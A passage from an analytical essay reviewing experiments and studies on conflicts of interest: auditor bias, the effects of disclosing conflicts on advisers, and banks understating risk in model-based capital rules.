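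The conditions may have made the auditors unusually careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate reflected badly on them. Their client was also imaginary and paid them nothing. A real client might have had a larger effect, though the experiment can't show how much larger.

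### Paying people to be impartial

For the other two experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public, many of them students, and gave them a reference measure. Groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, negotiated the sale of a company called E-Settle. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller stated what they thought the company was worth, and their agents endorsed the figure or suggested changes.

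Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The instructions asked agents for their most impartial estimate. A panel of eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents whose estimates came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. An agent who still favoured one side therefore gained nothing by it and risked losing the bonus.

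The agents still favoured their own side. The table compares their private valuations with the experts' figure and with the agents' own estimates of how much their role had influenced them.

| Agents | Average private valuation | Distance from the experts | Agents' own estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, seller's side | $17.6m | $3.6m above | $0.89m above |
| Experiment 2, buyer's side | $9.8m | $4.2m below | $0.13m below |
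| Experiment 3, seller's side | $16.5m | $2.5m above | $1.14m above |
| Experiment 3, buyer's side | $11.3m | $2.7m below | $0.61m below |

Moore and colleagues write that the sellers' agents in experiment 2 valued E-Settle at $2.9 million more than the experts did, but the average in their table implies $3.6 million. On either figure, the agents had noticed less than a third of their bias. The two groups of agents had read the same information, yet their valuations differed by almost $8 million, a gap that would remain even if the experts were wrong about E-Settle.

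The agents accepted in general terms that their role had biased them. Those in experiment 2 rated the bias in their private valuation at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But when they had to estimate the effect in dollars, their estimates were far too small. A firm that admits to "some commercial pressure" may also underestimate its effect, since recognising the pressure doesn't show how large a correction to make.

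The agents could also bet that their private valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', instead of the $3 million otherwise required for the bonus. Winning the bet doubled the bonus to $6. In experiment 2, agents with accurate valuations were no more likely to bet than the rest. In experiment 3, 57 per cent of agents bet, although only 25 per cent were close enough to win, and the agents' decisions were not reliably better than random betting. An outsider could therefore learn almost nothing about whether to trust a valuation from the agent's confidence in it.

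### Money and loyalty

Experiment 2 also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a commission that rose as their side got a better price. The rest received $3 plus up to $10 in further business, which their buyer or seller could award after the negotiation. If financial interest drives the bias, the agents on commission should have been the most biased and those on a flat fee the least.

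Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in private valuations between agents on the three pay schemes. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a better price, favoured their side. However, with 56 agents split by pay scheme and side, each group had only about nine people, and the sums were small. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, and it provides little evidence of what a fee worth millions would do.

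Pay did influence what the agents said openly. About half of those on a flat fee or commission endorsed the buyer's or seller's valuation without changes, but only 17 per cent of those hoping for more business did. The others suggested revisions, and two thirds of these revisions made the claim more extreme, with agents telling sellers to ask for more or buyers to offer less. Perhaps the agents thought this would make them look useful.

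Experiment 3 kept the flat fee and varied how much contact agents had with the person they worked for. Some never met that person, some sat beside them and only exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted first. These differences had no significant effect either. Agents who never met their buyer or seller leaned towards that side by $1.4 million on average and the others by $3.5 million, but the sample was so small that this gap could be chance.

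The bias may come less from wanting a particular result than from having spent time arguing for it. Once people have looked for reasons why a company is worth a lot, those reasons come to mind more easily when they try to be neutral. The agents had also seen the buyer's or seller's figure before forming their own, and may have stayed close to it. Their private valuations followed that figure, but the side they worked for still mattered after the researchers controlled for the figure.

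A fixed fee alone would therefore not make an auditor impartial. Whoever pays them, auditors read the client's figures first, work beside its staff and may spend months understanding its reasons.

### Is auditor independence psychologically impossible?

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) drew on earlier psychological research to argue that even the most honest auditors could not stay objective while companies hired and paid their own auditors. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the SEC, Bazerman and Loewenstein dismissed better training and stronger sanctions as remedies and called on regulators to eliminate the conflicts of interest instead.

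Auditors' defenders argued that nobody had shown that consulting for a client had compromised a single audit. At its hearings in 2000, the SEC looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think this was the wrong evidence to seek. An auditor who sincerely believes a client's accounts are sound has no corrupt intention to write down, so the lack of an incriminating memo doesn't show that she was independent.

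*An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000) tested whether loyalty to other auditors could counteract a client's influence. In the experiment, 44 pairs of business students played a game, with one student in each pair as manager and the other as auditor. The instructions never used words such as "audit" or "fraud". In each round, the manager chose to steal about 48, 70 or 88 per cent of an investor's money, and the auditor chose how much theft to expect. If the auditor expected more theft, the audit was more expensive but more likely to catch the manager. An auditor who missed the theft might have to pay damages.

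If the auditor expected the lowest level of theft and the manager kept to it, the auditor's expected payoff was about 22 points and the manager's about 47. If the auditor expected the lowest level but the manager stole the maximum, the manager's expected payoff rose to 66 points and the auditor's fell to a loss of about 4. The manager therefore had good reason to promise to steal little and then steal more. Auditors learned what their managers had taken only after 18 or 19 rounds, much as real auditors may wait years to learn that a client deceived them.

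In some sessions, managers could build a reputation in five practice rounds that did not affect pay, and could then send a message promising to take the lowest amount. In some sessions, King created ties among the auditors by having them introduce themselves, wear name tags, choose a team name and work together on a quiz. He also told them that he would post the name of the auditor who incurred the highest damages.

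| Setting | Auditors expected the lowest theft | Managers stole the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 46% |
| Managers' promises | 68% | 62% |
| Ties among auditors | 31% | 34% |
| Both | 48% | 51% |

The managers' empty promises made auditors more trusting, and the managers exploited that trust. Ties among the auditors brought trust back to a level not significantly different from the baseline. King concluded that group loyalty can neutralise the bias, and that independence is therefore psychologically possible.

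King's experiment weakens the claim by Bazerman and his co-authors that unbiased auditing is impossible, but it did not reproduce the conflict of interest they described. The auditors received a fixed fee, the managers could not dismiss them, and trusting a dishonest manager lost them money. King showed that managers could make auditors gullible and that group ties could make them warier, but he did not test whether group ties remove the bias that comes from serving a paying client. The experiment also does not show which part of the treatment worked. The threat of public embarrassment may have mattered more than the team names.

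The group ties cancelled the effect of the promises but left the auditors too trusting. Auditors who had heard promises still expected the lowest level of theft in 48 per cent of rounds, while managers kept theft that low in only 25 per cent.

The results from Moore and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the 1997 claim of impossibility, because auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected 71 per cent of its accounting treatments. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, which appears to describe an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that auditors were 30 per cent more likely to approve a client's numbers. That sounds larger than a gap of eight percentage points, though eight points could matter a great deal across thousands of audits. The experiments support the narrower claim that a conflict of interest shifts auditors' judgements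 and that trying to be objective doesn't reliably correct this.

### From one biased person to an organisation

Organisations rarely leave an important judgement to one person, and a group can correct some of its members' errors. In experiment 2, the sellers' agents gave valuations with a standard deviation of $7.4 million and a shared bias that made them $3.6 million too high on average. If the agents' errors were independent apart from this shared bias, averaging ten valuations would reduce the random part of the error to about $2.3 million, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to about $0.7 million. The average would still be $3.6 million too high. Similarly, a large committee whose members all want a product launched will give a more consistent answer than one member would, but an equally biased one.

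A group with opposing interests can be much more accurate. The average of the two sides' private valuations was $13.7 million in experiment 2 and $13.9 million in experiment 3, close to the experts' $14 million. Nobody in the experiments calculated this average, and it was accurate only because the two sides were equally large and biased by similar amounts. In most firms, far more people gain from a finding that the product is safe than from a finding that it is unsafe. This is a reason to give someone the job of arguing against a launch, although that person will become biased too, and a manager still has to weigh the two sides fairly.

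Internal review can add to a bias. When agents in experiment 2 suggested changes to the valuation they were reviewing, they made it more extreme far more often than they moderated it. That may be appropriate for a negotiator's assistant, but a safety reviewer who also sees the job as helping a project team make its case could similarly push a risk assessment further in the team's favour. The reviewer's signature would then make the assessment look more reliable than it was.

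According to research reviewed by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, people who must justify themselves to an audience with known views tend to move towards those views before they decide, often without realising it. After deciding, they look for reasons to defend what they did. Making staff more accountable to a manager who plainly wants a product approved could therefore make their judgement worse. People become more self-critical when they answer to someone whose expertise they admire, whose respect they need and whose opinion they can't easily guess.

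Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996), whom Moore and colleagues cite, found that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm. This fits King's result and is probably the best reason to think that an organisation can reduce its members' bias by changing whom they answer to. It also suggests why group loyalty, which can make an auditor careful in front of other auditors, can make her lenient once she feels that she belongs with the client's staff, as she may if she hopes to work there.

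Moore, Tetlock and colleagues hypothesise that audits such as Enron's went wrong through small compromises that grew over time, though they did not test this. An auditor might let a borderline practice pass one year, then excuse something slightly worse the next because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake. By the third year she approves a clear breach, and by the fourth she is helping to hide it. At each step she chooses between a certain, immediate loss and an uncertain future one, and people facing that choice tend to risk the later loss. The hypothesis suggests that a new auditor could help, because she would have no earlier decisions to defend.

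There is less evidence on internal dissent, and most of it comes from individual cases. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group that was meant to hold its auditors to high standards of accuracy and independence. The firm's most senior managers overruled the group's recommendations on the Enron account. The group had reached its own view of the accounts but had no power to enforce it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues want legal protection for such groups. That would help a reviewer who already disagrees with the firm, but not one who has come to share its view.

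## Whether disclosing a conflict of interest corrects for it

Regulators who leave a conflict of interest in place usually require the conflicted party to disclose it. In 2000, for example, the SEC made audit firms reveal how much each client paid them and for which services (Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*). The audience is then supposed to give a conflicted judgement less weight. This works only if people know roughly how much to discount it, and if the adviser doesn't behave worse after disclosing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*) tested both assumptions with jars of coins.

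### Guessing the value of a jar

The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators for six rounds, each with a different jar. Advisers examined the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator. The estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value.

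Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had no conflict of interest. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. Estimators in one of these two groups read a line in large bold type under the advice, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed, while those in the other read nothing about the adviser's pay. Advisers also recorded a private estimate and could earn a bonus for its accuracy.

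| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

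Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers' advice exceeded their private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, although it had risen by $4. Estimators earned less and advisers earned more, though both changes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The jars contained $18.16 on average, and the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. The guesses for individual jars were still further from the truth. Most people underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice was sometimes more accurate than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted the inflated advice could make a worse guess.

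Cain and his colleagues removed this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers had the prices of comparable houses and were fairly accurate when they had no reason to exaggerate. Each adviser kept the same estimator throughout and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by about $31,000 when the conflict was hidden and $52,000 when they disclosed it. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by an average of about $26,000, up from $11,000, but their earnings per house still fell from $1.37 to $0.87, and this time the fall was statistically significant.

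### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners believe them

Disclosure might make an adviser exaggerate more for two reasons. She may raise her figure because she expects the listener to discount it, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Or she may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the two explanations, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing, separately, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises the results. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought an obvious exaggeration would put listeners off. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less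 unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. This finding is about what people think is acceptable, so it is only indirect evidence of why the advisers in the jar and house experiments behaved as they did.

The estimators knew which way their advisers would lean but, unlike the regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model, had to guess how far. The advice also gave them a number, and people tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen, even when they distrust it. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which he and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50 per cent too high or too low, for questions such as the population of the United States. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have had some motive. The students' answers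 followed the suggestions, and a specific warning worked no better than a vague one. Every student received some warning, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without one.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, disclosing their interest raised compliance from 52 to 81 per cent, although people trusted the advice less. Refusing advice after a disclosure can look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, and people also felt pressure to help the adviser. They were much less likely to comply when an outside source told them about the conflict privately, or when they could choose in private or after a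 delay.

### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest, whereas a doctor can turn down a drug company's gift. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether people avoid conflicts they would have to disclose.

Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the correct number. When advisers had no choice about their conflict, disclosure again made things worse, raising their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92 and reducing the share of advisees who were right from 27 to 13 per cent.

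In the next experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the advisee was accurate or $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. The conflicted option attracted 63 per cent of advisers who knew that nobody would tell the advisee, but only 33 per cent of those who had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who were right rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Refusing the conflict cost advisers money on average. About three quarters of those who refused and explained why gave ethical reasons.

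A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced a similar pattern. Among advisers who could not disclose, 39 per cent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 per cent of those who had to disclose and 23 per cent of those who could choose. Advisees were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made it easy to read silence as bad news, as the theory of unravelling assumes. Otherwise, many of them might not have noticed the omission.

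These advisers all knew the right answer, so they could see that if they chose the conflicted option, they would be paid to mislead someone. But a doctor who believes that gifts don't affect her has less reason to refuse them, though she may still not want her patients to read about them.

### Reputation and punishment

*Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes an experiment in which some investors could punish bad advisers. The experiment paired 101 investors with 101 advisers. Each investor could put up to 100 points into an asset. Investors doubled their stake if they predicted the asset's value to within 10, and lost half of it if they didn't. The adviser knew that the value lay between 26 and 50 and earned more if the investor predicted a high number. In some sessions, investors could commit in advance to paying 10 points, if they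 lost money, to have a bad adviser fined 25 points.

| | Adviser's average distance from unbiased advice | Investor's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disclosure nor fines | 20 | 93 points |
| Fines only | 20 | 102 points |
| Disclosure only | 15 | 112 points |
| Both | 10 | 134 points |

Disclosure alone did not make the advice worse, perhaps because a suspicious investor could decline to invest and leave the adviser without a bonus. When investors could also fine advisers, the advice was significantly better than in the other three groups. The threat of a fine mattered more than the fines themselves, since only 15 per cent of investors in this group imposed one. An adviser who exaggerated by 20 could gain 8 points if the investor believed the figure, while the expected fine was only about 4 points. Advisers therefore either overestimated the risk of punishment or cared about something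 besides money.

The evidence is mixed on whether reputation prevents disclosure from doing harm. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the harmful effect of disclosure, but it shrank or reversed as participants gained experience and advisers built reputations. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that disclosure led to biased advice even though clients rated advisers from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose whom to consult. The adviser valued two jars of coins for the client and earned a 50-cent bonus if the client chose a particular one. When the bonus was secret, advisers did not favour that jar. When clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher, on average, if it carried the bonus than if it did not. The bias was small for jars worth about $18, and in the most cautious analysis it was only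 marginally significant. Clients who knew about the bonus were also about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the jar that earned it, for the same pair of valuations.

### Is the deceit too easy to see?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure worked well in the favourable experiments because the researchers made lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay in a narrow range. Many advisers gave figures outside it, and the feedback after each round often exposed them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, if the investor had asked for the fine, it fell automatically on any adviser whose advice was too far from the truth. Church and Kuang acknowledged that in real markets it is often hard to know whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck.

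Cain and Banker also criticise Sah (2019), who found that disclosure improved advice where professional norms put patients first. In some of her experiments, medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better, while financial advisers had room for doubt, so the better advice could have come from the medical norms or from having no excuse to recommend the worse option. Cain and Banker accept that disclosure may reduce deliberate lying, but they point out that most conflicted doctors sincerely believe in the treatment they recommend.

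Cain was defending his own experiments, and the article declares no conflict of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) defines conflicts to include professional and ideological stakes, which would probably cover his. His argument is still good, but the dots experiment suggests a refinement. Advisers in that experiment knew the exact number and their advisees had no way to find it out. Any inflated figure was therefore a lie, yet disclosure still made advisers exaggerate more. Disclosure probably helped in the favourable experiments because someone could catch the lie, and making the adviser aware of the lie would not have been enough. This would also explain Deck and Tracy's result, because their clients learned the value of the jar they chose but received only a rough signal about the other.

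### Payments to doctors and researchers

Deck and Tracy review several studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public, which provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Guo and Sriram (2017) found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. If doctors had only stopped favouring their sponsors' brands, prescriptions of generics should have stayed level or risen. The fall in both suggests that doctors became more cautious in general, which may or may not have been good for patients.

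A disclosure law can reduce the number of conflicted doctors without reducing the influence of the money. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the federal disclosure law of 2012 had little effect on the average payment, but that companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues (2019) found that in states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Doctors with little to lose may have given up the conflict, much as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers did, while those with the largest conflicts kept them.

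Patients seem to make little use of disclosures. Rose and colleagues (2019) found that disclosure made patients more aware of their doctors' ties to industry but did not change their trust in those doctors or how likely they were to attend an appointment.

Readers of medical journals are better equipped to discount a conflicted study. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) examined whether other researchers cite articles less often when their authors disclose ties to drug companies. Companies may choose better researchers, whose work would attract more citations anyway, so a raw count of citations could hide a real discount. Leuz and colleagues found signs of this selection, and controlling for the quality of articles and authors reduced the problem but did not remove it.

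### When disclosure helps

Disclosure is most useful to people who can act on it. Cain expects it to help institutional investors and other experienced buyers, who have seen enough conflicted advice to know how far to discount it. A second opinion can help people with less experience, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that it did so only under near-perfect conditions. People had to receive both opinions at once and know which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased. The CPSC could respond to Exponent's favourable analysis of the Rock 'n Play by commissioning Mannen's study, an option that parents shopping for the product did not have.

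Disclosure also helps when the person disclosing can give up the conflict. An auditor can turn down consulting work, and an evaluator of AI models might turn down shares in a developer if they would appear in a public register of interests. A company assessing its own product can't give up the conflict, since it will always gain from selling the product. Parents already knew that Fisher-Price made money from the sleeper, so they would have learned nothing from a notice saying so. They needed evidence about how the sleeper's angle affected an infant's breathing.

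Even a sophisticated audience needs someone to check the advice. In their experiment, Church and Kuang could fine advisers for bad advice because they had set the asset's value themselves. Outside the laboratory, checking advice requires a reference measure. Until one exists, disclosing a conflict gives readers a reason to doubt the advice but no estimate of its error.

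## Organisations' own risk estimates compared with what happened

Unlike most self-assessments, a bank's estimates of lending risk can be checked against measured outcomes. A large bank estimates the chance that each business borrower will default within the next year. Defaulting roughly means failing to repay debts as agreed. The bank reports these estimates to its supervisor, and a year later anyone with the records can count the defaults among tens of thousands of loans.

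### How an estimate sets a bank's capital

In 2007 Germany adopted the Basel II rules, which gave banks two ways to work out how much capital they needed. The standard approach required a bank to hold €8 of capital against a typical unsecured business loan of €100, regardless of the bank's own view of the borrower. Under the model-based approach, the bank put its estimate of the borrower's probability of default into a formula that produced a "risk weight". The bank then had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the loan multiplied by that weight.

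In the German data used in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), the median estimated chance of default is 0.38 per cent. The regulatory formula turns this into a risk weight of 65 per cent, so the bank must hold about €5.19 of capital against a €100 loan. An estimate of 0.54 per cent would raise the risk weight to 76 per cent and the capital requirement to about €6.09.

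A bank therefore gets the same reduction in required capital whether it lends to a safe borrower or describes a risky one as safe. The incentive to understate risk is greatest for borrowers who already look safe, because the risk weight rises steeply at low probabilities of default and then flattens out.

### The same borrower at two banks

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 of the largest chose the model-based approach. Supervisors had to approve each risk model first, so the banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, and the transition could take five years. During that time the banks estimated default probabilities for all these loans, but the estimates affected their capital only for the loans that had already moved. The table compares the loans that had moved with those that had not, from 2008 to 2012.

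| Average | Standard loans (estimate did not affect capital) | Model-based loans (estimate set capital) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Actual default rate | 2.17% | 2.59% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Recorded loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |

The banks' risk estimates were about a third too low when they were used to set the banks' capital, but slightly too high when nothing depended on them. The model-based estimates were too low in each of the five years, which included a downturn and a recovery.

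The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan in each group. Both banks were estimating the same risk, since a firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it was used to set the capital requirement. Correcting a gap of that size would raise the requirement for the median loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

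That comparison shows only that the estimates differed. To measure their accuracy, Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by estimated probability of default and compared each group's estimates with its actual default rate.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, using estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
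|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital these banks needed for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The loans that looked safest accounted for €24.4 billion of the increase.

Behn and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it probably overstates the shortfall somewhat. When loans are sorted by estimated risk, the lowest group includes many whose estimates were too low by chance, so even an honest but imprecise bank would seem to underestimate risk there. But chance errors would also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and in these data those estimates were also too low.

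### Did the banks know?

The banks charged more interest on the model-based loans, even when lending to the same firm in the same year. If they had believed their low risk estimates, they should, if anything, have charged less. Behn and colleagues take the higher rates as a sign that the banks knew the loans were risky but did not tell their supervisors, who could not see the rates.

The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the evidence on defaults. The German records did not include rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and firms' accounts, which they could do for only a small share of the loans. Rates also depend on competition and on the terms of the loan. Even if rates did reflect risk, the staff who set them may not have produced the bank's risk estimates, so information used in pricing could have been missing from those estimates.

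The pattern of the errors is harder to explain as an innocent mistake because, as in Colliard's model, banks were more optimistic when they had more to gain from it. Banks with less capital, and banks that relied more on lending for their income, estimated a lower probability of default for the same firm in the same year. The best-capitalised banks' estimates were higher than actual default rates. Larger banks, however, understated the probability of default less than smaller ones in the group.

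There is little sign that anyone deliberately lowered the estimates for existing borrowers. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in those estimates when the loans moved to the model-based approach. They traced much of the error to new lending. Estimates for model-based loans granted in the year after the reform fell further short of actual defaults than estimates for those granted in the year before. The shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 and 1 point larger in 2010. Standard loans showed no such difference.

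Banks had more room for judgement on new loans than on old ones, where a sudden fall in risk estimates would have attracted supervisors' attention. A bank's model can take account of the quality of a firm's managers or the strength of its competitors, and no one can prove that a loan officer left out an unfavourable impression. Behn and colleagues think the reward for low estimates led banks to use their models in ways like this, though their data don't show individual decisions.

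The approved models were good at separating borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, and slightly better at it than the models still awaiting approval. Their fault was in the general level of the estimates, so a supervisor who tested only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have missed it. Supervisors also had hundreds of models to check, mostly one at a time, and too few of a single model's borrowers may default in its early years to reveal a moderate bias.

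### Other explanations

Risk estimates can be too low even if nobody deliberately lowers them. When several banks compete for a borrower, the bank with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the business. The official records then contain its estimate but not those of its more pessimistic rivals. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out this "winner's curse", but a bank that won customers through optimism should have charged them less, and the banks they studied charged more.

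Banks may instead have chosen to move first the loans for which their models were unusually optimistic, but this would not explain why the errors were larger for loans granted after the reform. Some banks used a more advanced version of the approach, in which they also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. These banks had more freedom than the others, yet the gap between their reported risk and actual losses was wider. Rules that made banks keep using approved models as conditions changed therefore don't explain the gap either.

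Supervisors might have noticed the problem and tolerated it to encourage lending. Their later speeches and reforms suggest they were surprised, though public statements are not strong evidence of what they knew. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Under any of these explanations, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than the regulators intended.

### Trading losses and value-at-risk

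Banks also estimate how much they could lose on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade, usually with a measure called value-at-risk. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99 per cent confidence, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter with 63 trading days. This holds however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that doubles its bets should also double its reported value-at-risk.

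To set capital requirements, regulators multiplied the one-day figure by the square root of ten, to cover ten days, and then by at least three. The bank in the example, which reported $10 million, would need about $95 million in capital. If it reported $8 million, it would need about $76 million.

Regulators penalised inaccurate models by raising a bank's multiplier once it had five exceptions in a year, up to a maximum of four after ten. This was a weak deterrent, because a bank that understated its risk by a quarter needed the same capital at the maximum multiplier as an honest bank at the minimum of three (0.75 × 4 = 3). Before the exceptions occurred, it needed less. It did risk closer scrutiny, and in extreme cases the regulator could stop it from using its own model.

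*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers value-at-risk figures and exceptions from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks overstated their risk in calm years and badly understated it in the financial crisis. They averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The average for the whole period, 0.54, looks almost perfect only because these errors offset each other. UBS had 25 exceptions in a single quarter.

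A market crash can cause exceptions even when a bank estimates its risk honestly, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower relative to its assets, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the overall average. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank understated its value-at-risk by about 20 per cent, as in the example above. The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger after a bank's share price had fallen and when the whole financial system was under stress, which are times when raising new capital is especially expensive.

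The banks least prepared for the crisis might have had poor models and also lost the most capital, with neither causing the other. To address this, Begley and colleagues used the threshold at which penalties begin, which is five exceptions in a year. A bank with four exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to reach that threshold within the year, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those with fewer than four.

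I would expect some difference anyway, because a bank that has just had several exceptions probably has a worse model. Begley and colleagues reasonably assume that model quality doesn't change abruptly between three exceptions and four. But only 24 of their 445 observations were in the higher group, so it is hard to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise.

### The choices inside a model

A bank can lower its reported risk without entering a false number, because it chooses how its model works. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) examines three such choices at 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019.

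Banks can choose how they model losses, and their reported risk varied with those choices. It was about 10 per cent higher at banks that generated many random scenarios (Monte Carlo simulation) than at those that replayed past market movements. It was about 13 per cent higher at banks that scaled up a one-day loss figure to ten days than at those that modelled ten-day losses directly. It was about 50 per cent higher at banks that went beyond the required minimum of one year of past data.

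Outside turbulent periods, the choices that lowered reported risk did not lead to frequent exceptions, so banks were rarely penalised for these choices. Banks with little equity were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or more than a year of data, as one would expect if they wanted to save capital. They were also less likely to model ten-day losses directly, which does not fit that motive, because scaling up from a shorter period was associated with higher reported risk. A later version of the study, by Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), adds that banks using the softer simulation method reported less market risk but had more.

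Each of these choices is defensible on its own, and a bank might prefer the simpler method because its staff understand it better. An examiner who checks only whether the method is permitted will therefore miss the bias. To find it, she would have to check what the other permitted methods would have shown.

Tighter rules have not always helped. In 2013 American regulators changed their rules to capture trading risk better. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) found that American banks then reported lower risk and had more exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the bank's estimate. International regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from using its own models. Under the final Basel III package, those models can reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets by at most 27.5 per cent compared with the standard approach.

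### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug companies often pay for the trials that test their own products. Trials have strong protections against bias, such as random assignment to treatments and blinding, which hides from patients and doctors who receives which treatment. If good methods were enough to remove the influence of a conflict of interest, trial results should not depend on who paid for the trial.

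In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review combined the findings of 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

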